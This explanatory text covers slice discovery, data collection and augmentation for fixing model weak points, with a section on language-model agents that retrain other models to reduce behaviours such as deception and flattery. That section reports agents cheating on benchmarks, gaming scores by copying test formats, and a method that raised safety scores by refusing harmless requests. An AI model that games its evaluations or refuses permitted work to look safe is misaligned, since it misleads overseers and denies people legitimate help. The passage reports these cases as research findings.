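*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on four data sets with known weak points, such as land birds photographed over water. The paper's own method, also called CB-SLICE, works on models that first predict concepts people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use these to choose the class. It groups errors by the concepts that the model got wrong. The table shows the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group that belonged to the known weak point, averaged over the weak points in each data set.

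| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE (clusters each class separately) | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| *HiBug2* | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Spotlight (looks for dense regions of high loss) | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| k-means (clusters by similarity alone) | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |

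An engineer who looks at only the ten most typical images in a group can mistake a mixed group for a coherent one. On the bird pictures, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the known weak point, but only 17% of the whole group did. For CB-SLICE, 70% of the whole group did.

CB-SLICE needs more preparation than the other methods because someone has to supply concept labels and train a suitable model. The bird data had labels for the background and 112 features of the birds' bodies, and this detail can improve the diagnosis. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds over water, so water alone did not explain its errors. In one group of misclassified land birds, Konforti and colleagues found that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that almost always indicated a water bird in the training data.

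Bissoto and colleagues tested a simplified form of Domino on a more realistic case, a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups using about 22,000 images and measured the model's performance on about 22,000 others. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray. In 11 of the 15 groups, accuracy differed significantly from that on the remaining images.

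Some of these groups are more useful than others. In the worst one, the model flagged 98% of the normal hearts as enlarged, along with 98% of the enlarged ones. The method groups images partly by the model's output, so it can easily collect false alarms, and the researchers found nothing else that the group's members shared. Another group on which the model did poorly contained many patients with pacemakers, which gives engineers something to investigate. The results also depended on the outside model that supplied the embeddings. With a version of CLIP trained on medical data, the differences in accuracy were similar, but four groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none for ordinary CLIP.

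*Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that discovered groups may mean little to doctors. One remedy is to involve people during the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors a person should label as inside or outside a slice. On several slices of toxic comments, the best algorithms achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

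Other recent tools use general-purpose models to find weak points and describe them in words. *Symbal* (2026) looks for recurring mistakes in image captions, where a particular visual feature tends to go with a particular error. It identified the known mistakes in 63.8% of 420 data sets, nearly four times as many as the next-best method. Methods have therefore improved since Domino's 36%, but the two percentages come from different tests, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Both also measure only how well a method finds weak points that were already known.

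### Searching a simulator for failing scenes

With a simulator, engineers can create new scenes instead of searching a fixed collection. For a system like SMIRK, a scene might depend on the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting distance, walking speed and direction, and which of eight human figures is used. With 20 values for each of the first four, there are 1.28 million possible scenes. At ten seconds each, running them one after another would take about five months.

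A search algorithm is designed to find failures sooner. It runs some random scenes and gives each a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. It keeps the scenes with the smallest distances, changes them slightly, runs the new versions and repeats. Sahu and Carlan call such a score a fitness function. The choice of score determines which failures the search finds. Scoring by distance leads the search towards collisions, but not towards scenes in which the car brakes for a "ghost".

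Engineers can find out whether a simulated collision is an isolated error or part of a weak point by varying the scene and checking whether the system also fails at slightly different speeds and distances, or with other figures. Because the algorithm searches for failures, the share of failures among the scenes it tries does not estimate how often the system would fail on the road. A fault in the simulator's graphics could also cause failures that would not happen with a real camera, so engineers should try to reproduce the failures with real images.

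### Weak points that are only chance

When engineers test a model on many slices, some will probably look bad by chance. Suppose a detector has a true error rate of 6% on every slice, so it has no weak points, and engineers test it on slices of 100 images each. If they call a slice weak when the detector gets at least 12 images wrong, twice the expected number, each slice has about a 1.7% chance of being called weak. The table assumes that the slices do not overlap.

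| Slices searched | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 17 | Almost 100% |

An engineer who reports only the worst of 1,000 slices can present what looks like strong evidence of a weak point that does not exist. Retraining may then seem to fix it, because the next test will probably give a result closer to 6% even if nothing has changed.

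Bissoto and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 100 slices and a total risk of 5%, the accepted risk for each slice is 0.05%. In the example, this raises the threshold from 12 errors to 16. Rainy nights, with about 30 errors in 100 images, would still easily exceed it. But a slice with a true error rate of 12%, double the overall rate, would reach 16 errors only about one time in seven. The correction reduces false alarms but misses moderate weak points unless engineers have more images per slice.

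A slice discovery algorithm can draw a group's boundaries in countless ways, so it is hard to say how many candidates it has considered. Engineers can instead form a few hypotheses on one data set and test them on another. They should assign new images to a slice by what the images show, without looking at the model's answers. Domino uses labels and outputs to form its groups, so if it also uses them to sort the new images, it may collect the errors again and seem to confirm its own result. Johnson and colleagues avoided this by turning each group into a description and looking for new images that matched it.

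### Weak points outside the data

No search can find a weak point in a situation that its data or simulator does not contain. If nobody photographed rainy nights, neither Domino nor a person reading errors will discover that the detector fails on them. If a situation occurs in one of every 1,000 road images, a random test set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A simulator with eight human figures cannot show how a detector handles a person in a wheelchair unless one of those figures uses a wheelchair. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give engineers a false sense of security, since the model may still fail on slices that the tool did not find.

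Catalogues and lists of conditions are better at revealing what the data lack, because people can write them without looking at the data. An empty cell for rainy nights in a coverage table shows that those images are missing, but not how the detector would perform on them. Behavioural tests can also cover situations missing from the data, but only if the people writing the tests think of them.

For situations that nobody has thought of, Sahu and Carlan recommend running a monitor alongside the model in use to detect inputs unlike those in the data. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a version that records which patterns of artificial neurons become active on known data and raises an alarm when a new image produces a very different pattern. Such a monitor can alert engineers to unfamiliar situations, but the model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and it can fail on an image that produces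 a familiar pattern.

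## Turning a weak point into new training data

Once engineers have confirmed on fresh images that the pedestrian detector fails on rainy nights, they must decide what to change. They can photograph more rainy nights, alter the images they already have, generate new ones in a simulator or correct the labels. They can also keep the data as it is and change the model, the camera or the task. Each remedy works for only some causes, so a team that buys images before it knows the cause may waste its money.

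### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the failures | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The slice is rare in the training data | Collect real examples | Drive a camera car on rainy nights |
| The slice is rare, and real examples are dangerous or very slow to collect | Generate synthetic examples | Simulate a child running into the road |
| The model reacts to a change that should not matter | Alter existing examples and keep their labels | Shift the picture a few pixels |
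| The model relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer | Add examples in which the two come apart | X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain |
| The labels are wrong | Correct them | Have a second person label the dark images |
| The input lacks the information | Change the sensor or the task | Add a thermal camera, or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain |

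Real photographs are the safest choice for a slice that is merely rare, because they capture reflections, headlight glare and drops on the lens that a simulator's programmers might not think to include. However, a simulator supplies the correct label with every image and lets engineers set up scenes that nobody could stage on a road. With either source, the engineers need rainy-night images of vehicles as well as pedestrians. If they add only pedestrians, the detector may learn to label any dark, wet scene "pedestrian", making the car brake for people who aren't there.

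If a model relies on a misleading clue, new training examples have to weaken the link between that clue and the answer. More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose nine in ten training patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. If the hospital doubles the data set with similar patients, the proportion stays at nine in ten, and the drain predicts the answer as well as before.

Corrections should cover the test labels too. If people mislabelled 10% of the rainy-night test images, a perfect detector would have a measured error of 10% on that set, and new training data could lower this figure only by teaching the detector the same mistakes.

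Changing the task can take less work than any other remedy. For example, if the car should brake for any large object in its lane, the engineers can stop requiring the detector to tell pedestrians from cyclists.

Reviewing 100 failures gives a first estimate of how much new images could help. Suppose 20 of the failures have wrong labels, 30 are images that a person can't make out either, and the other 50 are clear. Then, of the 30% error on rainy nights, 6 percentage points are not model errors and 9 require a better camera. More data or a better model could reduce only the remaining 15 points.

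### How much to add

The number of examples matters as much as their kind. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, use the kind of learning curve that Chen, Johansson and Sontag fitted to each group, which also matches results from translation, speech recognition and image classification. Without the constant δ, the curve for the error on a slice is

error(n) = b · n^(−a),

where n is the number of training examples in the slice, b sets the overall level and a sets how steeply the error falls. The formula fails at both ends. With very few examples the model can only guess, although in Tae and Whang's experience a few tens of examples are enough to get past this stage. With very many, the error levels off at δ.

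The invented error figures for the detector can illustrate the formula. Suppose a is 0.3 for rainy nights, 0.5 for fine days and 0.4 for the other two conditions, and the engineers can add 1,000 new images. If all of them show rainy nights, the number of rainy-night images doubles, and the error on rainy nights falls from 30% to 30% · 2^(−0.3), or 24.4%. Since rainy nights make up a tenth of driving, overall error falls by 0.56 percentage points.

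| Where the 1,000 new images go | Images in that condition | Error in that condition | Fall in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 4,000 → 5,000 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 0.08 points |
| Fine night | 3,000 → 4,000 | 4.0% → 3.6% | 0.13 points |
| Rainy day | 2,000 → 3,000 | 5.0% → 4.3% | 0.15 points |
| Rainy night | 1,000 → 2,000 | 30.0% → 24.4% | 0.56 points |
| All four, in the old proportions | 10% more of each | | 0.20 points |

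Rainy nights give the best return even though their curve is the least steep, because the error there is high and the engineers have few images so far. The gain in overall error from one more image is approximately

share of driving · error · a / n.

This comes to 0.0009 points per image for rainy nights and 0.0002 for rainy days. The engineers would therefore do better to start with rainy days if a rainy-night image cost more than four and a half times as much as a rainy-day image. At equal prices, rainy-night images remain the better purchase until there are about 3,200 of them.

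At that point the detector would still be wrong on 21% of rainy-night images, while its requirement allows 15%. To halve the original error, the engineers need 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many images, so they would have to buy about 9,000. An engineer who wants the lowest overall error should spend the same budget differently from one who has to meet the requirement for each condition.

The estimate depends heavily on a. With a = 0.4, halving the error takes about six times as many images, and with a = 0.2 it takes 32 times as many. Engineers can get a rough value for a from the test described earlier, in which they train on half the images and compare the errors. If the error with half the images is 38%, a is about 0.34. If it is 31%, a is about 0.05, and halving the error would take more than a million times as many images.

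An error floor changes the result even more. If 10 of the 30 percentage points of error come from images that show too little to decide, only the other 20 shrink as data grow. Doubling the number of images then lowers the error to 26.2%, and reaching 15% takes about a hundred times as many images.

The calculation also assumes that images added to one slice don't affect the error on another, and that new images resemble the old ones in variety and quality. A thousand frames from one street on one wet evening would help far less than a thousand from different places.

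### Slice Tuner

Tae and Whang turned this kind of calculation into a program that divides a budget among slices. The user supplies the slices, which must not overlap, and the cost of an example in each. The program then chooses the number of new examples dᵢ for each slice i that minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ · Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1), where Lᵢ = bᵢ · (sᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ),

subject to the total cost being equal to the budget. Here sᵢ is the number of examples that the slice already has, Lᵢ is the loss that its curve predicts after the purchase, and A is the average loss. The first sum favours slices where examples lower the loss most. The second adds a penalty for each slice that is worse than average, and the setting λ controls how heavy that penalty is. The first sum gives every slice the same weight, however often it occurs in use, so engineers who care about overall error on the road would have to multiply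 each term by the slice's share of driving.

To fit the curves, the program trains models on random subsets of different sizes and measures each model's loss on every slice. It gives more weight to the larger subsets, whose results are more reliable, and averages several fitted curves. With ten slices, ten subset sizes and five rounds of updates, varying one slice at a time would take 500 training runs. Tae and Whang instead shrink all slices together, which takes about 50 runs. In one test, this cut the computing time from more than five and a half hours to 31 minutes, with nearly the same results.

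Since the first curves may be wrong, the program can spend its budget in stages. It limits how much each purchase may change the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest slice divided by that of the smallest. Suppose two slices have 10 examples each and, based on the curves, the program would add 10 to one and 40 to the other. The ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5. If the limit allows a rise of only 1, the program buys half of each amount, 5 and 20, and the ratio becomes 2. It then fits new curves and decides what to buy next.

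Tae and Whang tested the method on pictures of clothes, a mixture of clothes and handwritten digits, photographs of faces, and census records. They compared it with acquiring the same number of examples for every slice. In the tests below, all slices started at the same size, and the budget was 3,000 examples, or 300 for the census. Unfairness is the average difference between the loss on a slice and the loss on all the data.

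| Data | Loss before | Loss, equal purchases | Loss, Slice Tuner | Unfairness before | Unfairness, equal purchases | Unfairness, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothes and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

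On the clothes data, buying the same amount of data for every slice achieved almost 90% of Slice Tuner's reduction in loss but only about half of its reduction in unfairness, so careful allocation helped the weak slices more than the average. On the mixture of clothes and digits, equal purchases needed a budget 15% to 100% larger to reach the same loss as Slice Tuner.

The program's purchases were very uneven. In another test, which started with 200 pictures in each of ten classes of clothes and had a budget for 6,000 more, it bought 1,701 for one class and none for another. The loss was 0.302 when the program updated its curves along the way and 0.327 when it spent the whole budget in one step, partly because it then bought far too many pictures of one class.

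For the faces, Tae and Whang collected data from outside the original dataset. They paid online workers four cents for each photograph of a person of a given sex and race. A search took 68 seconds on average for Black men and 105 seconds for Indian women, so the program counted a photograph of an Indian woman as one and a half times as much work to collect. Some workers sent duplicates or pictures of the wrong kind, which the researchers had to remove. Engineers would collect data for rainy nights in the same slice-by-slice way. For the faces, it lowered the loss only from 0.562 to 0.547.

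The results on faces also contradicted the assumption that slices do not affect one another. When the researchers added only photographs of white men, the loss rose on most other slices but fell on white women, whose photographs were similar. Extra rainy-night images may likewise improve the model's performance on clear nights but worsen it on clear days.

Slice Tuner still beat buying equal numbers of pictures for every class of clothes when each class started with only 30 pictures and the learning curves were noisy. But measuring the loss took another 500 pictures per slice. A team with only 1,000 rainy-night images could hardly set aside half of them to fit curves.

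Training a large language model repeatedly is too expensive, so developers test data mixtures on a small model. The ZGCM Team, from the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute in China, describe such a search in *ZGCM-1* (2026). They tried different proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources on a model with 0.3 billion parameters and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They adjusted the mixture based on training loss and scores in knowledge, code and mathematics, then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on about 4.2 trillion tokens. The search used little compute, but it assumes that a good mixture for the small model also suits the large one. That assumption is worth checking, because the most influential harmful examples have been found to differ between model sizes.

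### Altered images

Augmentation means making new training examples by altering existing ones, and it takes almost no effort per image. It works well when the alteration matches a real variation, as with the random crops that improved the Inception network. Engineers who lack rainy photographs may be tempted to draw rain on dry ones.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how far such training carries over. They trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, using training pictures distorted in a particular way. One distortion, uniform noise, changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Another, salt-and-pepper noise, turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The results look much alike to a person.

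A network trained on pictures with uniform noise recognised such pictures better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, or about 6% correct with 16 categories. The human results come from almost 83,000 laboratory trials in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. People coped better than standard networks with nearly all of the twelve distortions tested, although they had surely never seen many of them before.

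The networks had learned to cope with one distortion, not with noise in general. Training on artificial rain might have the same effect. A detector could become very good at ignoring the streaks that one program draws and still perform poorly in real rain. Engineers who use augmentation therefore need at least some real rainy-night images for testing.

Newer classifiers trained on far larger datasets are less fragile. In stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT did far better on corrupted images than ResNet-50, but BiT is also a larger model, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from its training data.

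### Edited and generated texts

The equivalent method for text is counterfactual editing. A person changes a few words of an example so that its correct label changes, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, and adds the new version to the training data. Since the versions are otherwise the same, a model can tell them apart only by the words that determine the label. In principle, this helps models that rely on a misleading clue, because the clue now appears with both labels.

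In practice the gains have been disappointing. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding edited examples improved results on texts from other sources, but so did adding a similar number of ordinary new examples, and by just as much. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences in the data. On examples written to be difficult, the edited data could make models less reliable. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example does, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, although they remain useful for finding gaps in test data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) also examines whether edited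 examples are effective as training data.

A pair of texts probably carries information only about the words the editor changed. If most editors replace "good" with "bad", the pairs contain little information about irony or faint praise, and a model can do well on them by detecting a handful of adjectives.

Later work let software make freer changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares several methods on a mildly positive review of a film that "unfortunately" leaves the viewer a little sad. An earlier method replaced "unfortunately" with "luckily", which left the review positive when the goal was to reverse its verdict. A freer method reversed the verdict by keeping the sentence and adding that the film is "not a great one". But another version of the freer method produced a sentence about the end of the world that expressed no clear opinion. Freer methods produce more varied examples,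 but people have to check the labels of more of them.

### Language models that run the loop

By 2026, language models could carry out the whole loop on other language models, reading the failures, choosing or writing new data, then training and testing again. Such a system is called an agent because it runs commands on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed procedure to follow after each test. The agent looks at 15 randomly chosen answers, summarises the main kinds of failure and classes each as a problem with the data, the training or the way questions are presented to the model. If the data are at fault, it selects sources that address the failure. It then builds examples by cleaning, rewriting or generating text, and checks them for duplicates, corrupted or unrealistic examples and leaked test questions.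 Depending on the result, it trains on the data, rebuilds the examples or chooses a different source. The last option is for examples that are well made but address the wrong problem.

The researchers evaluated the agent on PostTrainBench, which pairs each of four small language models with each of seven tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and health. The agent had ten hours and one graphics processor for each pair. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score rose from 7.5% for the untrained models to 26.9%. The same agent without the procedure reached 23.2%, and the versions the models' own developers had trained reached 51.1%.

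Yu and colleagues removed parts of the procedure for one of the four models. Removing the data steps lowered the score from 32.6 to 29.1, and the agent generated synthetic data four times instead of 22. Removing the standard training routine lowered the score more, to 20.2. Even with the full procedure, only seven of 111 rounds of training and testing led to an improvement that the agent kept.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) gave agents more freedom. Six agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3, each had 16 to 24 hours and eight graphics processors per task to improve the same nine-billion-parameter model. They could change its training data, its training program and, in two of five tasks, the software through which it uses a computer. The average test score rose from 22.7% to between 31% and 38%, compared with 47.3% for the version trained by the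 model's developers.

The agents handled data in similar ways, keeping recordings of successfully completed tasks, dropping long or repetitive ones, removing duplicates and rewriting the examples in the test's format. Several runs suggest that choosing better examples helps more than adding more of them. On a test of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 nearly doubled its examples from 6,315 to 12,000, but the model it was training still solved 8 of 50 practice tasks. With 15,000 examples, it solved 5. Qwen 3.8 Max found that its model often declared a task finished too early, so it replaced some of its data with recordings that end with a check of the work. The total stayed at 16,000 examples, and solved tasks rose from 5 to 9. With only 50 tasks, either change in score could be partly due to chance.

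Other failures had nothing to do with the data. GPT-6 Astra trained the model on 1,536 examples of software repairs, and the model then solved 45 of 150 practice tasks. Records of its attempts showed that it was running the wrong installation of Python. Fixing this without retraining the model raised the score to 55. Expanding the training data to 4,096 examples left the score about the same, at 54, but a second pass over those examples raised it to 68.

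GPT-5.6 Sol tried to continue training an existing model but entered the wrong file path, so training started from random parameters, and the resulting model solved none of the 50 terminal tasks. With the correct path and the same data, the resulting model solved 12. Someone who saw only the first result might have discarded a usable data set.

### Data against misbehaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the loop to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents shared their results and tried to repair small language models, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. On every benchmark, the researchers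 measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

The score was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks. It would be zero if any benchmark showed no gain, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one.

The agents could change the training method as well as the data, but they could not write the training answers themselves or take them from a larger model. Of 1,601 methods, 94% used examples that a program had filled in from templates, 88% used public data sets and 74% used answers from the model being repaired. More than half included matched pairs, which apply the idea of counterfactual editing. For deception, one agent placed a statement in a passage and varied only whether it was true. The model learned to confirm the true version and correct the false one. Other examples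 contained harmless instructions that the model should follow, so that it would not learn to ignore everything added to a question.

For most kinds of behaviour, the better methods did not use more data than the worse ones. Typical data sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for invented facts. Data set size was clearly related to performance only for power seeking, where the weakest tenth of methods used an average of 286 examples and the strongest tenth used 530. The methods also differed in many other ways, so this does not show what adding data to a fixed method would do.

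In a separate test on flattery, Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted what the agents could change.

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus a loss term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The agents could achieve little here with data alone, however freely they designed it. The comparison covers one behaviour, one small model and one run per row.

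Data alone did much better on a far more capable model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training data and changing nothing else. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 data sets. The best had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and brought the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Open projects have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more for this stage. However, the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 had chosen among its data sets using the same audit that produced the 65%.

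### Fitting the data to the test

An automated loop improves whatever its test measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same weakness, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means that the model got worse. The results were similar with three benchmarks for harmful requests. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Methods that agents developed on several benchmarks did carry over to one they had never seen.

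Refusing more requests is another way to raise a safety score. When agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that reported a pedestrian in every dark picture would miss none on rainy nights, but it would make the car useless.

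The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and ten of these cases involved training data that copied the format of a benchmark. This kind of cheating is hard to separate from legitimate practice, because Yu and colleagues require their agent to study the test's format before it writes any examples, and the agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* did so without being told to. A model that answers in the wrong format scores badly even if it knows the answer, so part of a gain in score may come from learning the format and would not help in ordinary use.

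Separate test data catch some of this. Peng and colleagues gave the agents no access to the final test. GPT-6 Astra had the best practice score on the terminal tasks but scored 13.5% on the final test, below Kimi K3's 22.4%. Correcting a file path had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's practice score from 0 to 12 out of 50, but its final score was 8.9%, the same as the untrained model's.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers of *ZGCM-1* used agents to process data and run experiments. They found that the agents could run and monitor experiments with fairly little help, but that designing the model and its learning method depended more on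 human judgement.

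## Whether added data closes a weak point

Suppose the pedestrian detector gets 30 of 100 rainy-night images wrong. The engineers add those 30 images to the training data, along with many similar ones, and retrain. The new detector will probably get the 30 right, but this proves very little, because a large network can memorise even random labels. The engineers have fixed the whole slice, rather than just the reported images, if the detector also does well on rainy-night images that played no part in the repair. Either way, retraining may have made the detector worse on other kinds of images.

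A better average can hide such damage. Suppose the error on rainy nights falls from 30% to 15%, which just meets the requirement, while the error on fine days rises from 2% to 5%. If the share of driving in each condition stays the same, overall error falls from 6.0% to 5.7%, even though the detector now makes two and a half times as many mistakes on fine days, the most common condition.

### Questions written to fool a model

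One way to collect data on a model's weaknesses is to pay people to find them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether such data improve a model in general. The model's task was to read a short passage and answer a question by marking words in it. The researchers showed workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model, so a worker could double the pay by fooling the model with all five questions. Over seven months, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about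 $50,000.

The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages on which workers had fooled BERT at least once. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, each set contained two questions about that passage. The sets therefore differed in how people had written and selected the questions, but not in size or subject. The table shows how often RoBERTa, another language model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

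| Training questions | New questions that fooled BERT | Older questions written to fool BERT | Biomedical texts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 30.2% | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Random choice from workers trying to fool BERT | 48.0% | 31.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 20.0% | 41.3% | 44.0% |

Training on trick questions helped with other trick questions but not with ordinary questions about other kinds of text. BERT trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than BERT trained on trick questions on nine of twelve outside datasets, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them.

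Training on only the trick questions that had fooled BERT usually made results worse, perhaps because such a training set contains little of what the model already does well. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often.

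Engineers usually add examples the model got wrong to their old data instead of replacing that data. Kaushik and colleagues also tested this approach, starting with 23,100 existing questions. Adding questions that had fooled BERT raised its score on the SQuAD question collection from 32.5% to 47.6%, but adding ordinary questions raised it to 57.0%. On SearchQA, another collection, adding questions that had fooled BERT lowered its score from 11.3% to 8.7%, while adding ordinary ones raised it to 13.6%.

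### Twenty rounds of repair

A single round of collection may be too short to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds with models that had to decide whether a sentence follows from a given text. They used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday, so that they could cover the material thoroughly. In each round, workers wrote 550 sentences and other workers checked the labels. The researchers then retrained the model on everything collected so far, so the next workers had to fool a model that had already learned from earlier failures. For comparison, a second group of workers tried to fool the original model in every round, and a third group wrote sentences without seeing a model.

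The test was 979 sentences about the same paragraphs, which eight researchers wrote without trying them out on a model. The model trained on ordinary sentences was ahead after four rounds but then levelled off, while the model trained on sentences aimed at its latest version kept improving. After 20 rounds, the second model was right on 84.4% of the test and made 26% fewer errors than the first, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. People averaged 93.2% on the same test.

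Sentences written to trick the original model also ended up helping more than ordinary ones, though by a smaller margin, so updating the model explains only part of the gain. Trick sentences cost about twice as much each, but by the end, twice as many ordinary sentences would probably have added little, because the model trained on them had stopped improving.

Twenty rounds of added data improved the model on ten paragraphs, but on two collections of sentences about other texts, all the final models did about as well as the starting model.

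### Why the two studies point different ways

The results conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues collected trick questions in one round, and ordinary data also did better in the first rounds of Wallace and colleagues' longer study. Wallace and colleagues also trained on every sentence that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. This resembles the random selection that Kaushik and colleagues tested, which usually worked better than keeping only the questions that had fooled the model.

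The density of the data and the choice of test probably matter most. The longer study ended with roughly 700 training sentences per paragraph and tested the model on those same paragraphs. The question-answering study had about three questions per passage and looked for improvement on biomedical texts and news. Trick data helped in both studies on material like the training data, but neither study found a general improvement on other material. When the automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied in 2026 repaired a model against a single benchmark, they similarly closed most of the gap on that benchmark but almost none on two related ones.

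This suggests that many rounds of finding and adding rainy-night failures could improve the detector on rainy nights like those the engineers photograph. The engineers should not expect the same images to help in snow. In each round, they should also add ordinary images, including rainy-night images that the detector already gets right. These are inferences from language tasks, and Wallace and colleagues ask for similar experiments on other tasks and a wider range of texts.

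### One misleading clue replaces another

Researchers call a misleading clue, such as the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs, a "shortcut." *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when training images contain more than one shortcut. Its dataset, UrbanCars, consists of pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds, with a second object added to each image. The model has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars are paired with country roads and cows at the same rates. Both clues mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images.

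Engineers can repair the dataset by discarding training images until a clue no longer predicts the answer. If they know only about the object clue, they keep equal numbers of urban cars with hydrants and with cows, and do the same for country cars. The table shows accuracy on images with the usual mix of clues, then the change in percentage points when one or both clues are misleading.

| Repair | Accuracy, usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
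|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balance the objects | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balance the backgrounds | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balance both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the objects eliminated the model's reliance on them, but the loss from a misleading background grew almost fourfold. A team that tested only for reliance on objects would have missed this. Balancing both clues removed most of the reliance on either, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%, probably because equal groups can be no larger than the rarest one, which leaves about 1% of the images. Collecting more of the rare combinations would avoid shrinking the dataset, but it requires knowing about both clues first.

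Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where nobody had planted the clues. Many of its training photographs of cardboard cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the researchers put a watermark on every test image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. To make such a network rely less on texture, they then trained its last layer on pictures with altered textures. Adding the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a sign that the network depended on it more. Most side effects on ImageNet were smaller than this, and much smaller than those on UrbanCars.

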